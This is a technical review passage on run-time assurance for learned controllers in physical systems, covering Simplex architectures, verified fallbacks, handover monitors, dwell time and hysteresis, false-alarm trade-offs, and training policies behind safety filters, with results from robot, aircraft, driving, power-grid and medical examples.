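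Designers of larger systems usually use a smaller set that they can verify. The induction still works if the fallback keeps the system inside the smaller set, but the filter will reject some harmless actions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to reduce these rejections by using several verified fallbacks, since one may recover the system from states where another cannot. Neural networks can approximate the set for systems with many variables, but an approximation error may put an unsafe state inside it.

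The monitor can avoid calculating a large set by simulating the fallback for a limited time from the state that the policy's action would lead to. It accepts the action if the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in a small set already known to be safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of such end states: a ground vehicle at rest, an aircraft flying in a holding circle, and a spacecraft on an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbour. A longer simulation can reach these states from further away, which enlarges the recoverable set, but its predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

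### The Simplex architecture

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe the classical Simplex architecture in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. A decision module monitors the state and switches to a backup controller if the system could leave its safe region before the next decision. Engineers certify both the module and the backup in advance, but the advanced controller, which may be a learned policy, can have bugs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its run-time safeguards on the same architecture, so that a learned controller has authority only while the conditions that support its use hold.

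Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a version for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement two metres wide. A reinforcement-learning policy follows the path, and the fallback is a geometric method that steers towards a point further along it. Jäger and colleagues first looked for the region in which the fallback is stable, meaning that it brings the robot back to the path. They then had to exclude part of that region, because a stable controller can swing more than a metre away from the path before returning to it, which on a real pavement might put the robot in the road. The decision module predicts where the policy's action would put the robot one step later, and switches to the fallback if that state lies outside the reduced region.

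A large system may contain several controllers, each with its own fallback, and separate proofs for each do not necessarily amount to a proof for the whole. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the mission-planning fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station. The navigation fallback guarantees that limit, but the advanced navigation controller does not. If only planning switched to its fallback, the rover could run out of power on the way back even though the planner behaved as specified. The design therefore forces both to switch together.

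### Checking the fallback's plan while the system runs

Certifying a fallback in advance is often the hardest part, particularly for nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. The fallback can be a neural network or an optimiser that sometimes produces dangerous plans, because the decision module checks each plan before it relies on it:

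```
plan = a plan known to be safe from the starting state
at every step:
    candidate = policy's action, then the fallback's continuation
    if candidate passes the safety check in time:
        plan = candidate
    carry out the first command in plan and remove it
    (if only one command is left, keep repeating it)
```

A plan passes only if it is safe for all future time, including the endless repetition of its last command, under every assumed disturbance. By induction, the stored plan is then always safe from the current state, because it is safe at the start, remains safe after the system carries out one of its commands, and can be replaced only by a plan that passes the same check. The induction assumes nothing about the policy or the fallback. If a check finishes late, the controller continues with the stored plan, which is still safe.

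The design relies more heavily on the model and on the check, which now has to run online. It also needs an initial safe plan. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a similar induction over stored control sequences. Its guarantee holds for all later steps if the filter does not need to intervene at the first one, because passing that first check provides the initial safe sequence.

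Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a separate test with seven robots, the check allowed for sensor errors or disturbances and took about 2 milliseconds or less. The set of possible future positions grew with time because a stored list of commands cannot react to an error as a feedback controller would, so plans that must be safe against disturbances need more room.

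The second case used a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. An autopilot took the place of the policy and flew each aircraft straight across a circle, which would have led to a collision in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system, analysed mostly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot limit for a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and disturbed their straight paths much less.

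With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, six inches more than the required 1,500 feet. Such a small margin is possible in a simulation that the checker can predict exactly, but a real formation would need a buffer. It would also need faster checking. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so checking a 30-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about eight seconds, while the controller chose a new strategy every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe during the check, but the autopilot would seldom get control back without faster code or several processors.

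### Run-time assurance in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, also works by simulation. It repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and carries it out if the predicted path meets the terrain profile plus a buffer. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than an optimised one, and pilots recognise it from their training.

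Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, so any guarantee applies only outside those conditions. One possible fault shows why avoiding harm ranks above preventing collisions. If the inertial navigation system fails and reports the wrong attitude, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, causing a crash that the pilot alone would have avoided. Auto GCAS includes separate hardware and software checks to prevent this.

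The designers also quantified "do not interfere". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on this study, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

Safeguards can conflict even if each one works. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A modular design may avoid the ground first, as a human pilot would, and cross the boundary while doing so. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The first industry standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, includes an architecture with several recovery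 functions, but how best to design them remains an open research question.

### What an unproved heuristic provides

The inductive step fails if a heuristic replaces the verified fallback. The monitor may hand control to the heuristic in a state from which it cannot recover, so there is no bound on how badly the hybrid controller can perform. It may even do worse than the policy alone.

Suppose a policy avoids obstacles by changing lanes and succeeds in every test. An engineer adds the rule "within 20 metres, brake fully and hold the wheel straight". At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it now hits the obstacle at about 8.9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour). The rule has therefore made the worst observed result worse.

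The combination can be worse than both of its parts. Switching can bring the system into states that neither controller would reach on its own, and Jäger and colleagues note that switching back and forth can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

Heuristics can still be useful. The three-aircraft case shows that a fallback that fails on its own can be part of a proved design if something else checks its plans. Without such a check, a heuristic's test record is the only evidence for it.

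### Safe but not making progress

Mehmood and colleagues remark that "achieving only safety is trivial", since a decision module can reject every new plan and keep following the first one. The F-16s would then fly in circles until they ran out of fuel. They therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The policy always keeps control if it proposes only recoverable actions, if the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the decision module accepts every safe plan. These conditions are much stronger than those needed for safety. Even a policy that always keeps control may not make progress toward the goal.

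A constraint can also rule out the goal entirely. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. It can determine its position only where $\sin x$ is positive, which gives stretches of length $\pi$ with gaps of the same length between them. The drone starts at 0 and has to reach $9\pi/2$. A filter that keeps it where it can determine its position confines it to the first stretch. But the drone only has to avoid going more than $\pi$ time units without a position fix, and at full speed it can cross each gap in exactly that time and reach the goal. The paper's filter lets the drone leave these stretches and calls in a backup controller only when the drone would otherwise return to one too late.

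A deadline makes progress easier to guarantee because the remaining time can become part of the state. The monitor then checks whether the fallback could still finish in time, and the same induction applies. Phan and colleagues treat mission completion this way, requiring the rover to visit all its targets within a set time. Without a deadline, a monitor can keep success possible for ever without the system ever succeeding. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the filter theorem from avoiding bad states to more general specifications, and guarantees that the specification always remains achievable. A vehicle whose goal is to "eventually reach the depot" could satisfy this guarantee while circling the depot for ever. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in automatically generated robot supervisors, which always have a next move but can keep moving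 for ever in a part of their state graph that contains no goal.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured the gap between safety and progress in a driving simulator. A planner with injected faults skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted its limited fuel, often without any risk of collision. Each controller completed 108 runs. The fallback column gives the mean number of fallback activations.

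| Controller | Mission success | Restricted-zone violations | Fallback activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty planner alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| ORCA collision-avoidance filter | 0.40 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 0.44 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and mission state | 0.73 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

Simplex worked as designed but did not change the mission success rate. The collision-avoidance filter intervened far more often and had slightly worse results, although the differences from the planner alone are within sampling error. The monitor that checked the current mission state detected many of the faults, but often after the mission had become hard to save. Only the monitor that simulated a command's consequences before accepting it clearly improved the success rate. More than a quarter of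 its missions still failed, and it predicts only a limited number of steps ahead, so it does not prove that a mission will be completed.

### CALF-Wrapper: a proof of arrival without a proof of safety

CALF-Wrapper, the method of Malaniya and colleagues, reverses the usual guarantee by preserving the fallback's proven ability to reach a goal region and stay there. It chooses between the policy and the fallback using the policy's critic, a neural network that many reinforcement-learning methods train alongside the policy to estimate total future reward.

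The wrapper stores a benchmark $v^\dagger$, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. Outside the goal region, the policy acts at step $t$ if

$$\hat v(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu \quad \text{or} \quad U_t < \rho_t,$$

where $\hat v$ is the critic's estimate, $\nu$ is a fixed minimum improvement and $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When the first condition holds, the benchmark rises to the new estimate. The second condition gives the policy some extra turns with probability $\rho_t$, which shrinks over time. In all other cases, and by default inside the goal region, the fallback acts.

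The main theorem assumes that the critic's output has an upper limit, which the designer can impose by clipping the output, and that the probabilities $\rho_t$ have a finite sum. It also assumes that the fallback eventually reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Each time the first condition is met, the benchmark rises by at least $\nu$. If the critic starts at −100, has a limit of 0 and must improve by at least 0.5 each time, this can happen at most 200 times. With probability 1, the random condition is also met only finitely many times. After the last time either condition is met, the fallback acts alone and reaches the goal with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

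The argument applies from any state in which the policy leaves the system, so it cannot guarantee that constraints are met along the way. A car could leave the road, return to it and still reach its goal. Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem bounds the expected distance from the goal by the same $\Delta$ at every time step. The chance of exceeding a distance $D$ at some point in the first $T$ steps is therefore at most $(T+1)\Delta/D$. This bound grows with $T$, so in a long run it soon exceeds 1 and provides no information.

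Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks with policies saved at early, middle and late stages of performance. They compared six settings, from one that ignores the random condition to one that almost always lets the policy act. For the best-performing policies on three tasks, the table shows mean return and the share of 100 trials that ended in the goal region. "Guarded" is the second most cautious setting.

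| Task | Policy alone | Fallback alone | Wrapper, "Guarded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

The wrapper had a higher mean return than both of its parts, though its advantage over the policy alone on the cart task was not statistically significant. With poor policies, the wrapper could reach the goal reliably and still have a lower return than the fallback alone. On the underwater task, the weakest policy reached the goal in 5% of trials and had a mean return of −5,824. The "Guarded" setting raised the rate to 100% and the return to −1,889, but the fallback alone achieved −660, so a user with such a weak policy would have done better to run only the fallback.

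A guarantee that the robot will eventually reach its goal also doesn't ensure that it arrives before a fixed-length episode ends. In the fourth task, a robot could collect a treasure on the way to its goal. With the best policy and one of the more permissive settings, its mean return was 34.0, about the same as under more cautious settings, but it finished in the goal region in only 6% of trials because the fallback took over too late to get it there in time.

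The proof requires the critic's estimates to have an upper limit, but not to be accurate, and the results of a noise test are consistent with this. Malaniya and colleagues added random errors to the estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 200 times $\nu$, and used the most cautious setting. Every trial still reached the goal. At the highest noise level, however, return on the underwater task fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly what the fallback achieves alone, and return on the treasure task fell from 23 to −22, compared with −30 for the fallback. This is probably because one large error early in an episode raises the benchmark so far that later estimates can hardly exceed it, so the fallback stays in control.

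Malaniya and colleagues leave a method that guarantees both reaching the goal and satisfying the constraints to future work. In principle, the two proofs can be combined if a single fallback can do both from every state in the recoverable set. A safety filter placed after the wrapper would then replace unsafe policy actions with the fallback's actions, and would never need to block the fallback. The policy would still get only finitely many turns, and the system would stay in the recoverable set throughout. Such a fallback is hard to find. Full braking, for example, keeps a car safe but doesn't bring it to its destination.

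## Deciding when to hand over control and when to give it back

If a monitor could test exactly whether the system's state is in the recoverable set, the policy could stay in control until the last safe moment. For most systems nobody has calculated that set, so the monitor uses a substitute, such as a measured quantity, a prediction or a statistical test. Any of these can trigger a handover too late, or when nothing is wrong. The designer also needs a rule for when to return control to the policy.

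### A threshold on a measured quantity

The simplest monitor compares one reading, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a fixed limit. It is fast and easy to check, but it misses danger that depends on a combination of readings. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 6.25 metres from 10 metres per second. A 25-metre limit makes the car brake at four times the distance it needs at the lower speed, while a 10-metre limit triggers braking too late to stop it from the higher speed. Engineers usually tune the limit on recorded incidents, or set it for the worst combination they expect and accept some needless handovers.

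*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce such handovers in driving. It builds on Perception Simplex, in which a laser-based detector checks for obstacles that the car's learned perception has missed. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the car also makes emergency stops for objects beside its path. Synergistic Simplex takes lane boundaries from the learned system, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores the rest.

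In simulated tests, the researchers made the learned system miss an obstacle and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone always crashed, and both monitors always stopped the car. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it completed its route in only one of ten runs with the older monitor and seven of ten with the newer one. In a separate test with a different planner, the monitor sent the planner the obstacle's location and requested a new plan before overriding the planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

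Under the safety proof, the monitor can use a learned output only if that output is independent of the function being checked. A processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not qualify, because one fault could disable both the detector and its monitor. The proof also assumes static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the newer design is riskier than the older one by the paper's formulas.

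### Looking ahead with a model

A monitor with a model of the system can combine many readings into one prediction. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. At each control step, 20 times a second, the monitor calculates a set of boxes that contain every position the car could reach within the next second if it kept to the proposed command. If a box overlaps an obstacle, the track wall or the predicted path of another car, the fallback takes over. The first calculation uses long time steps, which make the boxes too large and cause false alarms. The monitor therefore repeats the calculation, halving the steps each time, as often as its 25-millisecond limit allows.

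This monitor misses any danger that arises after the one-second horizon. It also assumes that other cars will keep their present speed and direction, so it cannot predict a sudden swerve. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions in simulation by using a much longer horizon, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

The designer must also choose how much model error to allow for. The table shows how this choice affected how much of the time a learned policy drove the car. The policy learned by imitating another controller, not by reinforcement learning.

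| Assumed error in the car's parameters | Policy in control, exact position known | Policy in control, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 1.6% |

In the bottom right cell, the predicted boxes had grown so large that almost every command looked dangerous.

### Learning to predict violations

Where no model exists, a neural network can learn to estimate the risk from experience. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a safety critic to estimate

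$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k}\right],$$

where $c$ is 1 at the step on which a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. If the estimate for the policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a second learned policy, trained to reduce this risk, acts instead.

The designer tunes both $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$, and they interact because the discount largely determines how early the risk estimate crosses the threshold. If a violation is certain to happen in ten steps, the correct estimate is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ with a discount of 0.9, but only about 0.001 with a discount of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger a warning in the first case but not in the second.

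The critic must be trained on examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these in advance, for instance by steering a simulated robot into obstacles. In a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, though the main experiments used 20,000. Across six simulated tasks, their method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The critic's estimates are not guaranteed to be correct, and they are least reliable for kinds of failure missing from the recordings.

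A plain risk threshold also ignores whether the fallback would do any better. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, propose a method called SAILR that compares the two. It hands over control if

$$\bar Q(s, a_\pi) - \bar Q(s, \mu) > \eta,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the estimated future risk, $\mu$ is the backup policy and $\eta$ is the permitted difference. Suppose the policy's action has a risk of 0.30 and the backup's 0.28. A plain threshold of 0.1 triggers a handover that gains almost nothing, whereas SAILR with $\eta = 0.05$ leaves the policy in control. If the risks are 0.08 and 0.01, the plain threshold does nothing, but SAILR hands over.

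The backup has to be safe from the usual starting states, but not from everywhere. Wagener and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of a violation is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0, \mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q(d_0, \mu)$ is the backup's estimated risk from the starting states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\sigma$ allows for optimistic errors in the risk estimate. This bound is demanding in long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no such errors, $\eta = 0.05$ adds 5 to a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so the bound says nothing. To add no more than 0.05, $\eta$ has to be 0.0005 or less. Few learned estimates are that precise, so in practice designers will have to tune $\eta$ by experiment.

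### Testing whether a state resembles the training data

A policy is more likely to make mistakes in situations unlike those it trained on, and a monitor can look for such situations without predicting any particular failure. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* applies this idea to a simulated particle accelerator, where a policy sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. The fallback is extremum seeking, which varies the settings slightly and follows the changes that improve a measured score. It needs no model, but with 22 settings it can be slow or get stuck at a mediocre solution.

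The monitor observes the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, 16,000 numbers in all. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them, reduces these to a vector $z$ of three numbers. The researchers generated 700,000 beam profiles by randomly changing an expert's magnet settings, and used 680,000 of them for training. The monitor then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance,

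$$d^2 = (z - \bar z)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \bar z),$$

which measures how far $z$ lies from the mean $\bar z$ of the reference data, relative to their spread $\Sigma$. The policy acts if $d^2 \le \tau$, and extremum seeking acts otherwise.

The researchers created unfamiliar conditions by moving one magnet up to a metre along the beamline. They compared 128 profiles from this drift with 8,192 ordinary ones. Ordinary profiles mostly had distances of about 2 to 4, and profiles with a large displacement had distances of about 5 to 6. Since the rule uses the squared distance, a threshold of $\tau = 20$ would make it switch at a distance of about 4.5, between the two groups. The researchers describe $\tau$ as a calibration parameter. Lowering it makes the rule switch earlier but also reject more ordinary profiles.

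The experiment shows that the two groups separate, but it does not measure how often the monitor would miss a drift or raise a false alarm, or test whether switching would improve the beam. The reference profiles came from changes to an expert's settings, not from the policy's training runs, so a profile close to them may still be new to the policy. More generally, a state's familiarity does not determine whether the policy will fail there.

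### Comparing the two controllers' proposals

The monitor can also evaluate the action each controller proposes. In *Imitation Game*, Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024) built an agent that does this to control voltage in a power grid. At each step, a learned policy and a conventional voltage controller both propose settings for reactive power, the part of the power flow that operators adjust to raise or lower voltage. A component called the discriminator tests both proposals in a model of the grid and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The score gives equal weight to the voltages across the whole grid, the voltages the agent observes, and the share of the agent's nodes still in service.

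Scores fluctuate, so the discriminator compares running averages. After each new score $u$, it updates the average $y$ to $y + (u - y)/t$, where $t$ sets how slowly the average changes. Averaging prevents rapid switching but delays the response to a sudden failure. For example, with $t = 10$, the policy might have an average of 0.9 and the conventional controller a steady 0.7. If the scores for the policy's proposals suddenly drop to 0.2, its average falls below 0.7 only on the fourth bad step.

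Veith and colleagues tested the agent for 5,760 steps on a standard medium-voltage benchmark grid. It caused no violations of the grid code, even while the policy was learning. A policy that trained alone violated the code during training and never reached the maximum score. The grid model usually overestimated the scores because it left out the code's constraints, though this did no visible harm. These results are preliminary and come from one grid without other active participants. The discriminator picks the better of two proposals, so it could still choose an unsafe one if both are unsafe.

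Malaniya and colleagues avoid the need for a grid model or a second critic by using the policy's own critic to choose.

### Late handovers and unprepared fallbacks

A correct alarm is useless if the fallback can no longer help. In most of the Recovery RL tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, so the monitor had detected the danger, but the warning came too late or the recovery policy was too weak. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same alarm could be used to call a human supervisor, though a human would probably need an even earlier warning.

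Some actions cannot be reversed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback can switch off the pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body, so a monitor that waits for low blood glucose will often act too late. The paper's monitor simulates each proposed dose and rejects it if glucose could fall too low even with the pump switched off afterwards.

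Engineers often test a fallback from ordinary starting states, but a handover may start it at high speed, close to an obstacle or with the actuators in an unusual position. The accelerator design has a similar problem. Extremum seeking starts from the policy's recommended magnet settings, which saves time if they are good, but it takes over when the monitor has flagged the policy as unreliable.

In the racing-car experiments, Musau and colleagues used an unproved fallback, a cautious version of a gap-following controller. It steers towards the widest opening, drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops within half a metre of an obstacle. It eliminated collisions in all 12 settings in which the main controller followed a fixed path. But when the main controller was the ordinary gap follower, two slow settings, one with obstacles on the track and one without, each went from no collisions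 in five runs to collisions in all five. The main controller and the other cars were driving at 0.5 metres per second, so the slower fallback may have got in the other cars' way. A useful test is to record the states in which handovers happen and start the fallback from each one.

### Switching back and forth

A monitor with a single threshold can switch controllers at every step if its signal fluctuates around that threshold. The accelerator rule has this weakness because it compares each new distance with the same $\tau$ and ignores earlier steps. Such switching can destabilise a system even if both controllers are stable, as discussed in the previous section.

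One remedy for rapid switching is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for handing over control and giving it back. A grid controller might hand over at 95% of a line's limit and give control back only below 85%. If the load changes by at most two percentage points per step, at least five steps pass between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap of this kind guarantees a minimum time between switches. The guarantee fails if the signal can jump across the whole gap, as a noisy sensor reading might.

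The other common remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the active controller has to stay in charge. Suppose that under either controller, the deviation from the target after $t$ steps is at most $\kappa \rho^t$ times the deviation at the switch. Here $\kappa$ allows for a temporary overshoot, and $\rho < 1$ is the rate at which the deviation then shrinks. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) shows that the state stays bounded if the dwell time satisfies

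$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the minimum dwell time is 11 steps. If the system switches controllers every five steps, each period can multiply the deviation by $3 \times 0.9^5 \approx 1.77$, and after ten switches the deviation could be about 300 times its original size. The formula requires every controller in the set to be stable, and designers seldom know $\kappa$ and $\rho$ for a neural policy. For linear systems with unknown dynamics, *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates the dwell time from data and uses a fallback until the learned controller passes a stability test.

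A dwell time can be dangerous. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) prefers hysteresis because the system's output can drift into another controller's range before the dwell time ends. In a hybrid controller, the dwell time should therefore apply only to the fallback, so that the monitor can take control from the policy at any moment. Jäger and colleagues do this in their path-tracking controller, where the fallback has to stabilise the system before the policy may return. They also describe a looser version, average dwell time, which permits some quick switches if the average interval between switches is long enough.

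The racing car's policy regains control only after its commands have passed the safety check for 30 control steps in a row, or 1.5 seconds. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) uses a similar condition, "Risk OK for T seconds", and proves that adding it preserves the controller's convergence to its goal. The wait also lets the learned controller start from a better state.

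### Returning control and retraining the policy

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. One brief alarm could therefore deprive the system of the policy's performance for the rest of a mission. Neural Simplex adds an automatic return to the policy, called reverse switching, and retrains the policy while the fallback is in control.

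Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the policy. The monitor can simulate the policy for several steps and return control if no new handover would occur, or it can wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary. The second condition is easy to calculate for their simulated rover, which has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a sensor allowance of 0.01 metres, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The policy regains control only at 0.81 metres or more. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at top speed. A poor return rule can waste time but cannot make the rover unsafe, because the monitor still checks every action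 the policy proposes.

While the fallback drives, the policy runs in "shadow mode". It keeps proposing actions, and a simulator calculates the state each would have led to one step later. If an action would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set, the policy receives a large penalty and learns from it, even though the rover never carries out the action.

The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and stayed in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions.

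| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 20,000 updates | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |

The 71,000 retraining updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the situations that had caused handovers. For the artificial pancreas, the designers deliberately started with a poorly trained policy. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

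The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training, retraining and testing, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to a new course. Retraining also produces a new policy, which the earlier tests did not cover. The safety argument still holds, but any claim about performance needs new tests.

### What false alarms cost

Danger is rare in most systems, so even an accurate monitor can trigger mostly unnecessary handovers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 steps are dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It triggers 99 necessary handovers and $0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$ unnecessary ones, so fewer than one handover in a hundred is necessary.

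Whether this matters depends on the fallback. Assume that the policy fails on every dangerous step and never on a safe one, so that it would fail 100 times on its own. Let $p_d$ be the chance that the fallback fails after a needed handover and $p_n$ the chance that it fails after a needless one. The expected number of failures is

$$1 + 99\,p_d + 9{,}999\,p_n,$$

where the 1 is the danger that the monitor misses.

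| Fallback fails after a needed handover | Fallback fails after a needless handover | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0% | 10.9 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 20.9 |
| 10% | 1% | 110.9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 60.5 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100.5 |

In the fourth row, the fallback rescues the system in 90% of dangerous states and works in 99% of harmless ones, yet the hybrid controller fails more often than the policy alone. The two fail equally often when $p_n = (1 - p_d)/101$. Even a fallback that always rescues the system from danger does more harm than good if it fails in more than about 1% of needless handovers.

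The best threshold therefore depends on the fallback as well as the monitor. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers detection to 90% but cuts false alarms to 0.1%, which gives 90 needed and about 1,000 needless handovers. With $p_d = 10\%$ and $p_n = 1\%$, this change reduces expected failures from 110.9 to 29. If needless handovers are harmless ($p_n = 0$), it raises them from 10.9 to 19.

A dwell time keeps the fallback in control for longer after each false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the policy runs for about 100 steps between false alarms. If the dwell time is 30 steps, the fallback controls the system about 23% of the time, almost always unnecessarily.

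## Training the policy with the expert in the loop

Engineers often train a policy first and add the rules afterwards. Suppose a policy has learned to drive along the edge of a track, and an action filter then keeps the car half a metre from the edge. The policy steers out, the filter steers back, and the car zigzags, which engineers call chattering. A policy that trains behind the filter can learn a smoother line. But the filter blocks the policy's bad actions before they have consequences, so the policy may never learn to avoid them and may fail once the filter is off.

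*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured both effects on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The highest possible return was 250. Training behind the filter penalized each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe.

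| How the policy trained | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without the filter, with a penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Behind the filter, small correction penalty | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Behind the filter, correction penalty ten times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding the filter after training reduced the first policy's return by about 10%. Training with the filter on recovered about 14 of the 22 lost points, and a simple penalty for breaking limits recovered about 10, but the standard deviations were 14 to 17 points. The filter made a much larger difference during training, when the drone broke limits on 0.2% of steps instead of 67 to 83%. It also made each training step take about five times as long. Without the filter, the policy in the bottom row kept its return but broke the limits again, so the filter has to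 stay on after training.

### Whether a filter limits what the policy can learn

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a perfect filter does not limit the policy's final performance, even though the filter removes options. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

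The highest return a policy can earn behind a perfect filter equals the highest return of any safe policy. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same return with or without it. Any policy that runs behind the filter executes only safe actions, so it cannot do better than the best safe policy. Because the filter is a fixed function of state and action, the learner still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the usual convergence results apply.

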